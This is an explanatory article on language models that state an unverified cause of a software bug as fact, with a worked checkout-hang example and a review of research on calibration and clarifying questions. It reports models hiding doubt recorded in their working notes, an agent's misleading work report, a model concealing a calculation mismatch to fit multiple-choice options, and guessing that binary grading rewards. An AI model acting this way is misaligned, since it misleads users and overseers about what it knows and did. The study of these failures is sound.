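# Confabulated diagnoses: when language models state an unverified cause of a bug as fact

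## What a confabulated diagnosis is

People who debug software with a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) often give it a few typed lines and ask what is wrong. A confabulated diagnosis is an answer in which the model states one specific cause as established, although nothing that anyone observed singles that cause out. The cause may even turn out to be the right one. Take this report about an online shop:

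> Since Tuesday's deploy, checkout sometimes hangs for about 30 seconds, then works. No errors in the log.

A deploy is the release of a new version to the live servers. At least four causes fit every word of the message.

| Cause | What happens during the 30 seconds | Why the log can stay empty |
|---|---|---|
| Exhausted database connection pool | The application keeps a fixed set of open connections to its database. All of them are busy, and checkout waits for one. | A connection comes free and the order goes through. |
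| Slow payment provider | Checkout has sent the charge to an outside company and waits for the answer. | The answer comes late, but it is a normal answer. |
| DNS timeout | Checkout looks up another server's network address by name. The first name server stays silent until a time limit runs out. | A second name server answers. |
| Lock left by a migration | The deploy changed the database's tables with a script, called a migration. A process left over from it keeps locking a table that checkout must write to. | The lock lifts and the write completes. |

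The apparent clues don't help much. A new release can hold connections longer, call the payment provider differently, look up a new server name or include a migration, and the provider may have had problems of its own that week. Programmers often set time limits to thirty seconds, so the number could come from almost any layer. Software mostly logs failures, but in all four stories every step eventually succeeds.

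The hang is the symptom, the problem someone observed. The root cause is the fault that produced the symptom, and removing that fault stops the symptom. Restarting the servers might end the hangs for a day by emptying the pool, but the root cause would still be there.

The message is also an underspecified report, meaning it lacks facts that would distinguish the possible causes. Coding models often get requests with little detail. Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, sorted 718 opening requests from real sessions by the information in them, and 88% contained a problem statement and little else, perhaps a date or a link. Only 7% of the problems in two versions of SWE-bench, a widely used test set drawn from GitHub issues, were that bare. One of their examples is "Server crashes on empty input, fix it." It names the input that triggers the crash, so someone with the code could probably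 reproduce it in a minute. The checkout message is longer but gives no way to reproduce the hang. *Asking What Matters* (2026) categorised the gaps in 112 underspecified SWE-bench issues and found that 65% lacked information about the error itself, which the shop's report also lacks.

### Four replies to the same report

A model could answer the shop like this:

> The new release is exhausting your database connection pool. Checkout waits until another request returns a connection, which is why it hangs and then works. Increasing the pool size will stop the hangs.

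This is the confabulated diagnosis. It describes connection pools correctly, and the mechanism would explain the symptom. But no observation from this shop points to the pool rather than the lock, and the phrase "which is why" presents a possible cause as a proven one. The paragraph would read just as smoothly with "a lock left by the migration" in place of the pool and a few other words changed.

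The opposite failure is also common:

> This could have many causes, and I can't be certain which without access to your system. It may be the database, the network or an external service. I suggest checking your configuration before making changes.

All of that is true, but it is a blanket hedge, a disclaimer that covers the whole answer without identifying which claim is uncertain or how to check it. The user already knew the cause was unknown, which is why they asked.

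A model might ask something instead:

> Which database are you using, and which version?

This question isn't based on any analysis, though asking is often the right thing to do. All four causes can occur with any common database, so the user uses a turn to give an answer that doesn't narrow them down, unless the version happens to have a known bug.

The last reply takes a position and shows how to overturn it:

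> My leading guess is the connection pool. A new release can easily hold connections longer than the old one, and a request waiting for a connection may not log an error. A slow payment provider, a DNS timeout or a lock left by the migration would look the same from what you describe. Timing each step of one slow checkout would help tell them apart. If the 30 seconds pass before the application gets a database connection, I'd suspect the pool. If they pass inside a query, I'd suspect the lock. If they pass in the payment call, timing the name lookup separately would help show whether DNS or the provider is slow.

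The other three causes are its rival causes, meaning that they also fit everything observed so far. The timing is a discriminating check, an observation that would come out differently depending on which cause is the real one. If the guess about the pool is wrong, the user loses very little, because the same measurement shows the mistake and suggests which cause to check next.

*JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how two versions of one diagnostic system handled a data-centre incident in which a surge of connections coincided with heavy load and storage trouble. The plain version marked the case as resolved and gave disk saturation as the cause. The other version, which had to record competing hypotheses, rated an application overloaded by the connections as the most likely cause. Its record is more useful to an engineer than a confident diagnosis of disk saturation, because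 it kept two alternatives open, listed the missing evidence and marked the case as stalled.

In a chat window, the user can still ignore a bad diagnosis. The risk is greater with an agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps, because it can act on the diagnosis itself. A model commits to a diagnosis when it asserts one cause, or acts on it by editing code or submitting a fix. An agent that raises the pool size without saying why has still committed to the pool as the cause.

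A diagnosis is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often such diagnoses are right. Suppose a team collects a hundred bug reports with as little detail as the shop's, and the pool is the cause in forty of them. A model that gave the pool a 40% chance each time would be calibrated. If it instead wrote "it is the pool" each time, it would be wrong sixty times, and readers could not tell from the wording which forty diagnoses were right.

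### Where the word comes from

The word "confabulation" comes from the Latin *fabula*, meaning "story", and entered medicine through work on memory disorders. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* credits Korsakoff with first describing it, in amnesic patients. In 1901 Bonhoeffer identified a distinct type, "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient fills a memory gap with made-up content.

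*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, whose memory was impaired after frontal brain damage. When asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but he has been married for 30 years. When asked how he could then have four children, he says they were adopted, which is also false. Henry can't retrieve the correct information and gives an answer that is plausible given what he does know, without intending to deceive anyone.

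Healthy people also confabulate, and Bortolotti's example from an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson is closer to debugging. Shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to take the one furthest to the right. When the experimenters asked why, the shoppers mentioned qualities such as softness or colour. They named the sort of cause that usually explains why someone picks a pair of stockings, just as connection pools are a usual explanation for a checkout that hangs.

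The comparison with Henry is limited because he sincerely believes what he says, while it is disputed whether a language model believes anything. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) therefore claims only a structural analogue, in which a model generates plausible explanations disconnected from the actual causal processes. The term "confabulated diagnosis" likewise describes how a claim relates to the evidence for it, so it applies without a theory of what goes on inside the model. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" more narrowly, for incorrect outputs that persist no matter what one changes at the time of asking. Under that definition, an output that happens to be correct can't be a confabulation.

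### Lying, inventing a fact, and being wrong

Lying requires knowledge that the confabulator lacks. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) uses the word for cases where a model knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one, such as instructions to play a salesperson who must sell at any cost. The model hasn't been given the cause of the shop's checkout hang, so it has no true answer to withhold. Bortolotti defines deceit more broadly, to include reporting what one knows to be *ill-grounded*. By that standard, a model would come close to deceit if its working notes listed all four possible causes and its reply then stated as fact that the pool was the cause. The reply alone doesn't show whether this happened or the model confabulated.

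An invented fact is easier to catch than an unproven cause. If the first reply had added "your pool allows ten connections", the user could have checked the number in the configuration file. But connection pools do run out of connections, and the file won't show whether this one did on Tuesday. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models for inventions in code, using requests that involved impossible tasks or plausible things that don't exist. In 43% of the hallucinations, the code used only real packages and ran fine, and the falsehood was in a comment, a function name or the surrounding explanation. Even then, the reader had a definite claim to look up. Anthropic's 2026 system card for the model Claude Mythos 5 counts the two failures separately, with 41 of 886 sampled uses under unverified guesses stated as fact and 3 under invented details.

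A false diagnosis can also be an ordinary error. Suppose the team times a slow checkout, sees that the 30-second delay occurs during the payment call, and blames the provider. A week later, an engineer discovers that a proxy on the shop's own network had been delaying the call. The diagnosis was false but not confabulated, because the team had an observation that distinguished the provider from the other causes they were considering.

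Accurate observations don't guarantee a sound diagnosis. In *FaulT-Bench*, Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026) sent three agents trouble tickets about healthy computer networks. The agents' own probes disproved the reported symptom, but in the runs that went wrong, they kept probing until they found a real but harmless condition and presented it as the root cause. This happened in 17% of the answered runs with the standard tickets, and in 47% when the tickets were rewritten so that the reporter was unsure and gave no addresses or device names. The shop's checkout really does hang, so "nothing is wrong" isn't an available answer there, but the flaw is the same. Each observation can be accurate without any evidence linking it to the stated cause.

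### A correct diagnosis can still be confabulated

Suppose the user follows the first reply and enlarges the pool, and the hangs stop for good. The model was right, but its diagnosis was still confabulated because it stated the cause as fact without verifying it.

Clinical definitions often require a confabulation to be false. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines confabulation as "the generation of false memories without intention to deceive". In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) gives the counterexample of a hypochondriac who seems to remember, on little or no evidence, having had thyroid cancer. He did have it, but no doctor ever detected it, so his story is true by luck. Bortolotti concludes that ill-grounding defines confabulation better than falsehood does.

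Bernecker himself finds that standard inadequate because, he argues, some genuine memories are poorly grounded and some confabulations are well justified. His own standard is whether the apparent memory depends on the earlier experience in such a way that a different experience would have left a different memory. The two standards agree about the checkout report, and his provides a handy test. The user would have typed the same two sentences whether the cause was the pool, the provider, the name lookup or the lock. Since the model has only those sentences, it would have blamed the pool even if the lock were the cause, random variation aside. Its success is therefore no evidence that it can diagnose this particular fault. It may well have learned that pools are the more common cause, which is a decent reason to put the pool first but not to drop the other three.

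Evaluators can score whether a diagnosis is correct separately from whether the reasoning behind it is sound. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of language models that diagnose cloud failures, checks whether a model names the correct location and type of fault, and also looks for defects in its reasoning, such as unsupported causal links.

In real projects, the true cause of a bug is often never established. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, classified 339 claims that agents had made about their own work and then retracted or corrected when a user objected. In 25 of them, the agent had presented a cause as established without observations that isolated it. (The sample includes only claims that agents took back, so it can't show how common such diagnoses are overall.) In one case, an application played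 no sound. An assessment the agent had delegated suggested that one audio component *might* not be receiving a signal, but the final report stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data". The agent wrote a replacement that built successfully, but a successful build doesn't show that the original component was at fault. Someone later got the sound working by bypassing the whole processing chain, which had other parts that could have caused the problem. The claim about the component may be true, but the agent didn't have enough evidence to state it as fact.

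A wrong diagnosis puts the fix in the wrong place. In *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), an agent that had read a planted false diagnosis edited the function named in the diagnosis and added a redundant, incorrect fix. A wrong diagnosis also ends the search too early. Once the shop has enlarged its pool and closed the ticket, nobody times the slow checkout, and the lock remains.

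## Why models name one cause when several fit

A model that names the shop's connection pool as the cause may do so for several reasons. Its training may have rewarded guessing. The bug report's wording may have been familiar enough to prompt an answer, or the user may have asked for a cause so plainly that the model supplied one. These explanations can all be true at once, but some have much stronger evidence than others. An explanation is *shown* for debugging if someone has observed it there, *supported* if the evidence comes from related tasks or also fits other explanations, and *conjectured* if it is little more than a plausible mechanism.

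### Grading that rewards a guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare a language model to a student who can't answer an exam question. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, the student should always guess. Most tests that developers use to compare models work this way, so a model that guesses scores higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure.

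Suppose the shop's report appears in such a test, and the pool is the true cause in 40% of reports like it. Answering "It's the pool" earns 0.4 points on average, while "I don't know" and a request to time one slow checkout both earn zero. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were 5%. Kalai and colleagues prove the general result that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer.

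Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers. The examiner picks a confidence threshold t and states it in the instructions. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the 40% guess about the pool is worth 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The last column below is for a model that has seen the timing of one slow checkout and is now 80% sure.

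| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering, because no single model can be best when the required level of caution is unstated. They also want this rule added to the popular tests, since a separate honesty test has little influence when every leaderboard rewards guessing.

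Software tests can also reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten popular tests, including SWE-bench, which awards credit only if the model's patch passes the project's unit tests. Nine of the ten grade answers as right or wrong and give nothing for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still rank an honest "I don't know" below a fair answer with something invented in it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), by other researchers, repeats the argument without a new test, also listing SWE-bench, and adds that training can also reward long, confident answers regardless of accuracy.

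Training doesn't necessarily produce the behavior that scores best. Kalai and colleagues offer a proof and a survey of tests, but they don't train the same model under both grading rules and compare its answers. Ordinary grading also rewards checking. As the first row of the table shows, an agent that can time the checkout itself doubles its expected score by doing so. The incentive therefore explains why an agent would still name a cause after its checks failed to find one, a point Kalai and colleagues make about models with search tools. It explains less well why an agent would skip a check that takes a minute. Settling on one cause too early may be a better explanation for that.

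Kalai and colleagues' mathematical bounds on how often models err don't cover errors that nobody can judge from the question and answer alone. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about mobile phones. The shop example is also such a case, because the message doesn't contain the true cause. The scoring argument still applies, since it only requires that the model can't determine which answer the grader will accept.

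Some tests already penalize wrong answers. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics, adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for an abstention, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model was 11% more accurate on this test than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also hallucinated 6% more. Whether extra guessing counts as progress depends on the size of the penalty. If those figures are percentage points of all answers, the net score rises by 5 points at t = 0.5 but would fall by 7 at t = 0.75.

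More computation doesn't necessarily make a model more careful. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 4.6* that, at higher effort settings, an earlier model often gave a wrong answer when it would otherwise have said "I don't know".

The guessing explanation is supported for debugging. The arithmetic behind it is certain, and a leading software benchmark rewards guessing, but attributing a particular confabulated diagnosis to that incentive is an inference.

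### Familiar words can switch off "I can't answer"

Another explanation comes from studying the model's internal computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, arrives at its answers. The researchers built a more readable substitute for parts of the network from 30 million "features", which often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then graphed how the features affect one another and tested the graph by suppressing or swapping features in the real model. Haiku normally completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

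*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that Haiku by default says it can't answer questions about people. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features, which suppress this default and let the model answer. This can also happen when the model lacks the fact that the user wants. In a review of the paper, ht0324 gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whose name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal in such a case.

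The words "deploy", "checkout", "hangs" and "30 seconds" in the shop's message are common in writing about software. If familiar wording also suppresses the "I can't answer" response for bugs, a model would be most likely to name a cause when the symptom is common. That would be a problem because common symptoms, such as a hang, tend to have many possible causes.

But applying the finding about names to bugs is an inference. Answering a question about a name depends on whether the model has stored a fact, while a model diagnosing a bug may know plenty about connection pools and still lack the one observation from the incident that would identify the cause. Even for names, the evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming to show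 how widely it applies.

When Anthropic reviewed Opus 5's behaviour during training, it found a related habit. In some instances, the model treated what it remembered about a system or library's behaviour as ground truth, with no way to verify it. This fits the familiarity and guessing explanations equally well, and the familiarity explanation is a conjecture when applied to debugging.

### Reasons that come after the answer

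The same study of Haiku casts doubt on models' explanations of their own answers. The researchers traced how the model adds 36 and 59. Part of the process resembles a memorised table, in which a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" promotes answers ending in 5. A separate path estimates the total. When they asked the model how it had got 95, it described a valid method that differed from the one they had traced. It gave the standard school procedure of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

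This is close to what the shoppers did with the identical stockings. If it also happens with bugs, the clause "which is why it hangs and then works" in the first reply to the shop may have played no part in the model's choice of the pool. The model could have chosen the pool because pools are a common cause, then written a mechanism to fit. Asking "how do you know?" would produce more text of the same kind. The user could already see that the mechanism was plausible, and would still not know whether it operated on the shop's servers.

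Applying this finding about arithmetic to bugs is also an inference. An explanation given afterwards can still be accurate, and an agent's explanation may refer to a log line or measurement that anyone can look up. The finding is a reason to give weight to those observations, and very little to the agent's account of how they connect.

### Bug write-ups by people who knew the ending

A model first learns to write by predicting existing text, and much of the public text about bugs probably comes from people who had already found the cause. Engineers write up an outage once it is over. Programmers usually post the solution that worked on a forum, and the description attached to a fix explains what the fix repairs.

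Suppose a hundred bug write-ups each begin with a checkout that hangs for 30 seconds. In forty of them, the author then states as fact that the connection pool was the cause, having spent two days proving it. The proof may be in a private log, or nobody may have written it down. A model that learns to continue these texts is trained on the symptom and the confident diagnosis, but not on the two days of investigation. It could even learn the right proportions, blaming the pool 40% of the time and a lock or the payment provider the rest of the time, and still state each cause as if someone had checked it.

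In a partial parallel, Kalai and colleagues show that learning to imitate text, as models do in this first stage of training, produces some errors even if everything in the text is true. Where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, they expect a model fresh from this stage to give wrong answers at a rate at least equal to the share of such facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, it should get at least a fifth of them wrong. The model has even less to go on for the cause of the shop's hang, which appears in no training text. But this result is about factual errors and doesn't establish that write-ups teach a tone of certainty.

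This explanation is a conjecture, and there are decent reasons to doubt it. Public bug trackers also contain many open tickets, requests for logs and guesses that later turned out wrong. Developers then train models further, which changes their tone a good deal. A first test would be to count how often the first answer to a vague public bug report names a cause and how often it asks for more information. That count would not show how much of the habit survives the later training.

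### Doubt that never reaches the user

The explanations so far could hold even if the model doesn't register that it is guessing. But Anthropic found cases in which Opus 5 called its answer a guess in its working notes and left that out of its reply.

The evidence comes from the final phase of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. Anthropic used software built on Opus 4.8 to summarise roughly 1.5 million attempts across thousands of training environments. Various Claude models then read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person examined the noteworthy claims. The clearest worrying pattern was that models gave confident final answers that their thinking text, the notes they write before replying, didn't support.

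In one transcript, a model is given a picture puzzle about folding a cube. It writes in its notes that B is the typical answer to this classic problem, and it chooses B because it has no clearer picture. Its reply to the user says that only one option keeps the diagonals consistent along the shared edges, but the notes contain no such analysis. The case also resembles both of Lindsey and colleagues' findings, since the answer came from the problem's familiar look and the reasons came afterwards.

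More rarely, the reply gave a different answer from the one in the notes. In one case, the model was estimating how likely some code was to compile. Its notes repeatedly returned to 0.85, but it submitted 0.82 without explanation. The difference is too small to matter in practice, but it shows that a reply doesn't always match the conclusion in the notes.

Anthropic says a surprising number of answers sounded confident when the model was unsure, but it gives no rate. Most of the cases were mathematical. Claude models did nearly all the reading, so any kind of overconfidence they don't recognise would be missing from the findings.

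Some of the other evidence is nearer to everyday debugging:

- Anthropic staff who tried early versions of Opus 5 complained of overconfident and unsupported claims, "often followed by theatrical retractions". Outside testers reported much the same.
- Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 check a draft of the assessment against internal records. It judged that the draft understated the problem, because measurements of trial use suggested an elevated rate of confident claims that the model later withdrew.
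- The same check flagged that Opus 5 could pass on claims from helper agents without verifying them. The agent that was working on the silent application made the same mistake.
- In some training attempts the model blamed a visible defect on its environment and declared the task done.

Anthropic also found evidence in a model's internal activity, using a tool that translates it into short descriptions. It applied the tool to transcripts that its monitors had already flagged for problems. When the model invented facts, the descriptions often identified the content as a fabrication. Because Anthropic chose flagged transcripts, mostly from an early version of the model, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

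Opus 5 did very well on two tests that resemble debugging. The first gave it an unfamiliar command-line tool and a teammate's example command that wouldn't have worked, and scored whether it read the documentation before running anything. Opus 5 scored near the top of the scale. The second asked it to find out why a job was failing, with confusing evidence that could lead a careless investigator to take a healthy machine out of service. It reached the right conclusion every time. But the right decision in every problem on the second test is to leave things alone, so a model can score well by being hesitant rather than thorough. Anthropic says this is why the older Opus 4.7 outscored Mythos 5. Both tests measure whether a model acts carefully, so a model could pass them and still give a user an unverified cause as fact in a chat where it takes no action.

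It is unclear whether the pattern has changed since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated scenarios. Opus 5 also had the best results when it came out, yet the review of its training still found the confident guesses. A better audit score is therefore weak evidence that the guesses have stopped.

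The problem may affect more than one company's models. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.5 showed a rise in overconfident answers on realistic traffic, but large improvements in other kinds of misreporting. OpenAI suspects that false positives may account for the rise and plans to investigate.

There is evidence that models sometimes doubt a diagnosis of a bug without reporting the doubt, and the silent application is one clear case. We don't know how common this is. The thinking text records only part of what a model computes, and asking the model for a percentage raises the separate question of what that number measures.

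### Questions that presuppose an answer

Someone who asks "What's causing this?" assumes that there is a cause to name and that the person answering can name it. A colleague who can't name it can say so. A model may be less likely to do that, because it has usually been trained heavily to give people what they ask for.

Multiple-choice questions make the pressure to pick an answer easy to see, because one of the options is supposed to be correct. In one case found by Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5, the model calculated a company's working capital as 5,700 minus 2,400, or 3,300, which wasn't among the options. It picked option J, about 3,600, and its notes show it deciding to leave out a subtotal that would have exposed the mismatch. Anthropic saw cases at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The training review also found instances of the model inventing missing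 inputs instead of pointing out that they were missing, which a model could also do when a bug report comes without a log.

Bug reports can also contain a false premise, as did the tickets about healthy networks that Tseng and colleagues sent to agents. The agents blamed a harmless oddity far more often when the tickets were vaguer. Those tickets also held less information, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of pressure from the question.

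A user may go further and suggest the cause, for example by writing "it's the database again, isn't it?" MASK, a test of honesty, measures whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under similar pressure from a user or a developer's instructions. On 904 prompts, Opus 5 did so slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos Preview, and less often than the other models in Anthropic's comparison. In the shop's case, the model has only a guess rather than a belief, and a guess is presumably easier to change.

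Telling a model it may decline to answer doesn't reliably stop it from guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The test was done in May 2025 and covered a single fact, so it is better evidence that this method can fail than of how often it fails with current models.

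Evidence from debugging supports the idea that a question can push a model to name a cause. Models supply causes that bug reports only assume exist, but the tests don't separate the effect of the question from a general readiness to guess.

### The remedy each explanation predicts

A user who reads one confident reply could not easily tell which of these competing explanations is correct, but they imply that different changes would help.

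| If the source is… | Status for debugging | …then this should help |
|---|---|---|
| Grading that rewards guessing | Supported | Tests and training that charge for a wrong cause and give credit for a useful question |
| Familiar wording | Conjectured | Training on common symptoms with the deciding fact left out, so that a well-known topic stops counting as sufficient evidence |
| Reasons written after the answer | Conjectured | Asking for observations that a person can check, and ignoring how well the explanation reads |
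| Write-ups by people who knew the cause | Conjectured | Training on investigations as they unfolded, dead ends and open tickets included |
| Doubt left out of the reply | Supported | Comparing the reply with the working notes, and penalising certainty that the notes lack |
| A question that presupposes a cause | Supported | Asking which causes fit and what would tell them apart |

Developers are already working on the first of these. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) extends the idea from tests to training, with the aim of getting models to reason about their own uncertainty.

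A model's working notes can help distinguish some of these explanations. If the notes list the pool, the lock and the provider but the reply mentions only the pool, the model considered other causes and left them out. Teaching it more about databases would not fix this. If the notes, like the reply, mention only the pool, then the grading, the familiar wording or the training text is a more likely explanation, and a rule about copying doubts into the reply would not help because the notes contain none.

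Most of these changes are up to the companies that train models, but users can change the question they ask. Instead of asking what is wrong, the shop's owner could ask, "What could cause this, and what should I measure first?" That way, the owner doesn't assume that two sentences are enough to identify the fault.

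## Judging whether the report can support a diagnosis

When the shop's owner asks what could cause the hang and what to measure first, the model has to start by identifying what the message leaves out. Some missing details make a diagnosis impossible, while others hardly matter.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) sorted the gaps into six kinds. They used GitHub issues from SWE-bench. Experts had already scored these issues from 0 to 3 for missing detail to select a clearer subset of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. The researchers took 112 issues that scored 2 or 3 and categorised the experts' reasons. One issue can have several gaps, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

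| Kind of information | Share of the 112 issues that lacked it | In the checkout message |
|---|---|---|
| Error information: what exactly fails | 65% | The owner describes the hang, but not which step takes the 30 seconds. |
| Implementation details: how to build the fix | 37% | Missing, but they only matter once someone has found the cause. |
| Expected behaviour: what should happen instead | 33% | Obvious. Checkout should finish promptly. |
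| External references: outside documents or systems | 15% | There is no list of Tuesday's changes and no word on whether the payment provider had trouble. |
| Reproduction steps: what triggers the problem | 12% | "Sometimes" could mean at busy hours, with one payment method or at random. |
| Version and environment | 3% | The owner doesn't name the database or give the size of the connection pool. |

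(The paper's discussion swaps the figures for error information and expected behaviour. The ones above come from its table.)

The categories cover what a programmer needs to write a fix, which is more than a diagnosis needs. For the shop, the most important missing detail is where the 30 seconds are spent. The trigger is the next most important, because if only card payments hang, the payment provider is a much more likely cause. Asking about all six would seem thorough, but it would waste most of the owner's effort.

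### How much accuracy a thin report costs

*Asking What Matters* also measured how missing information affects an agent's ability to fix issues. GPT-5 rewrote complete issues to remove one to three kinds of information, and an agent built on an open coding model then tried to fix 700 of the rewritten versions. Removing facts is also a way to test for confabulated diagnoses. The agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full text to 23.7% with the rewritten versions. A statistical method that divides the credit for success among the kinds of information gave error information the largest share, nearly twice that of implementation details. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is only a rough guide, but it makes sense for debugging because an error message or a stack trace (the list of function calls that led to a crash) often points to the part of the code that failed.

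Those figures are about fixes, but Yu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested diagnosis itself in *AutoEmpirical*. They gave five language models 684 issues about deep-learning software written in JavaScript, whose root causes experts had already labelled. The models only had to choose each cause from a list with 17 specific entries and their definitions, yet the best model matched the experts on just 49% of the issues.

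Yu and colleagues suspect that the issue reports lacked the code and context the models needed. They didn't test the models on fuller reports for comparison, so some of the errors may be due to the models themselves, which date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well do better. Still, a model with that accuracy would mislead its user about half the time if it stated each cause as fact.

### Asking, looking and assuming

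*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, sorts agents into three groups by how they respond to vague requests: those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those that answer as if nothing were missing. The confident reply about the shop's connection pool belongs in the last group. A debugging agent can also look for the missing fact on its own.

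The choice depends mostly on where the fact is. The pool size is in a configuration file and Tuesday's changes are in the version history, so an agent with access should read them. The owner may be the only one who knows whether customers had complained before Tuesday, or whether someone changed a server setting by hand.

Models sometimes ask for information they could find themselves. Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, let agents question a simulated user who had the full issue. One model, Qwen 3 Coder, asked which files needed changing, was told, and then found the same files again by searching the code. It solved 52% of the issues where it obtained file locations and 55% of the issues where it did not.

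The opposite mistake is to ask for something the user can't know. *Asking What Matters* gives "What is the internal state of the cache manager?" as an example. "What URL appears in the error message?" is a better question because the user only has to read the screen.

Proceeding on a stated assumption makes sense when the next step is easy to undo, or when it would be the same whichever cause is right. An agent could write, "I'm assuming the hangs began with Tuesday's release. I'll log how long each checkout step takes, which will help even if the hangs began earlier." The owner can then correct the assumption if it is wrong.

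### What a question is worth

Suppose a model's best guess at a cause is right 40% of the time. A wrong fix takes 120 minutes, because someone has to write it, release it, see it fail and undo it. Asking a question takes 10 minutes, and the answer raises the chance of being right to 90%. The correct fix takes the same time either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

- Guessing now costs 0.6 × 120 = 72 minutes on average.
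- Asking first costs 10 + 0.1 × 120 = 22 minutes.

In general, a question pays for itself when it costs less than the cost of a wrong fix multiplied by the gain in the chance of being right. Here that is 120 × 0.5, so asking is worthwhile as long as it costs less than an hour. The result reverses if one of the numbers changes enough:

| What changes | Average cost of guessing | Average cost of asking |
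|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 min | 22 min |
| A wrong fix costs only 15 minutes | 9 min | 11.5 min |
| The guess is already right 85% of the time | 18 min | 22 min |
| The answer raises 40% only to 45% | 72 min | 76 min |
| The question holds up the work for 90 minutes | 72 min | 102 min |

A setting that an engineer can switch back in seconds belongs in the second row. "Which database are you using?" belongs in the fourth.

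The last row is the one to worry about in practice, because people take time to reply. Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues (2026), in *BRQGen*, measured this in the public bug trackers of Home Assistant, a home-automation system, and Brave, a web browser. When maintainers requested information within an hour of the report, the median reply came about half an hour later at Home Assistant and an hour and a half later at Brave. When they took more than four hours to ask, the medians were roughly 10 and 13 hours. If all work stopped during the wait, only the half-hour reply would beat guessing in this example. But an agent can read code while it waits, and the figures are a good reason to ask straight away. (They don't prove that asking early speeds up the reply. Maintainers may respond sooner to reports from people who are easy to work with.)

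Reporters answered 73% of follow-up questions in a small earlier study that Sungur and colleagues cite. If the model has to fall back on its guess when no one replies, asking takes an average of 10 + 0.73 × 12 + 0.27 × 72, or about 38 minutes, which is still little more than half the time guessing takes.

People debugging real systems don't know these probabilities precisely, so the calculation is most useful for spotting cases where one option is clearly better, such as asking a ten-minute question that could prevent a risky change to a live database.

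### Do models ask when they should?

Models have tended not to ask for missing information. None of the six tested in *Ambig-SWE* did so by default, even when the issue had lost most of its detail. Grading that rewards guesses may be part of the reason. Even when encouraged to ask, most of them struggled to tell issues that lacked detail from complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, at 89% accuracy.

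*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, in which the gaps are hidden inside the tasks. The test has 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. People planted three to five "blockers" in each task, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or contradictory instructions. The agent could question a simulated human, who supplied the missing fact only if the question was about one of the blockers and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

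The designers checked that models almost never passed without the answers, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time with all of them. Here are the software results, with three attempts allowed per task:

| Model | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Share of blockers it resolved | Share of its questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
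| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

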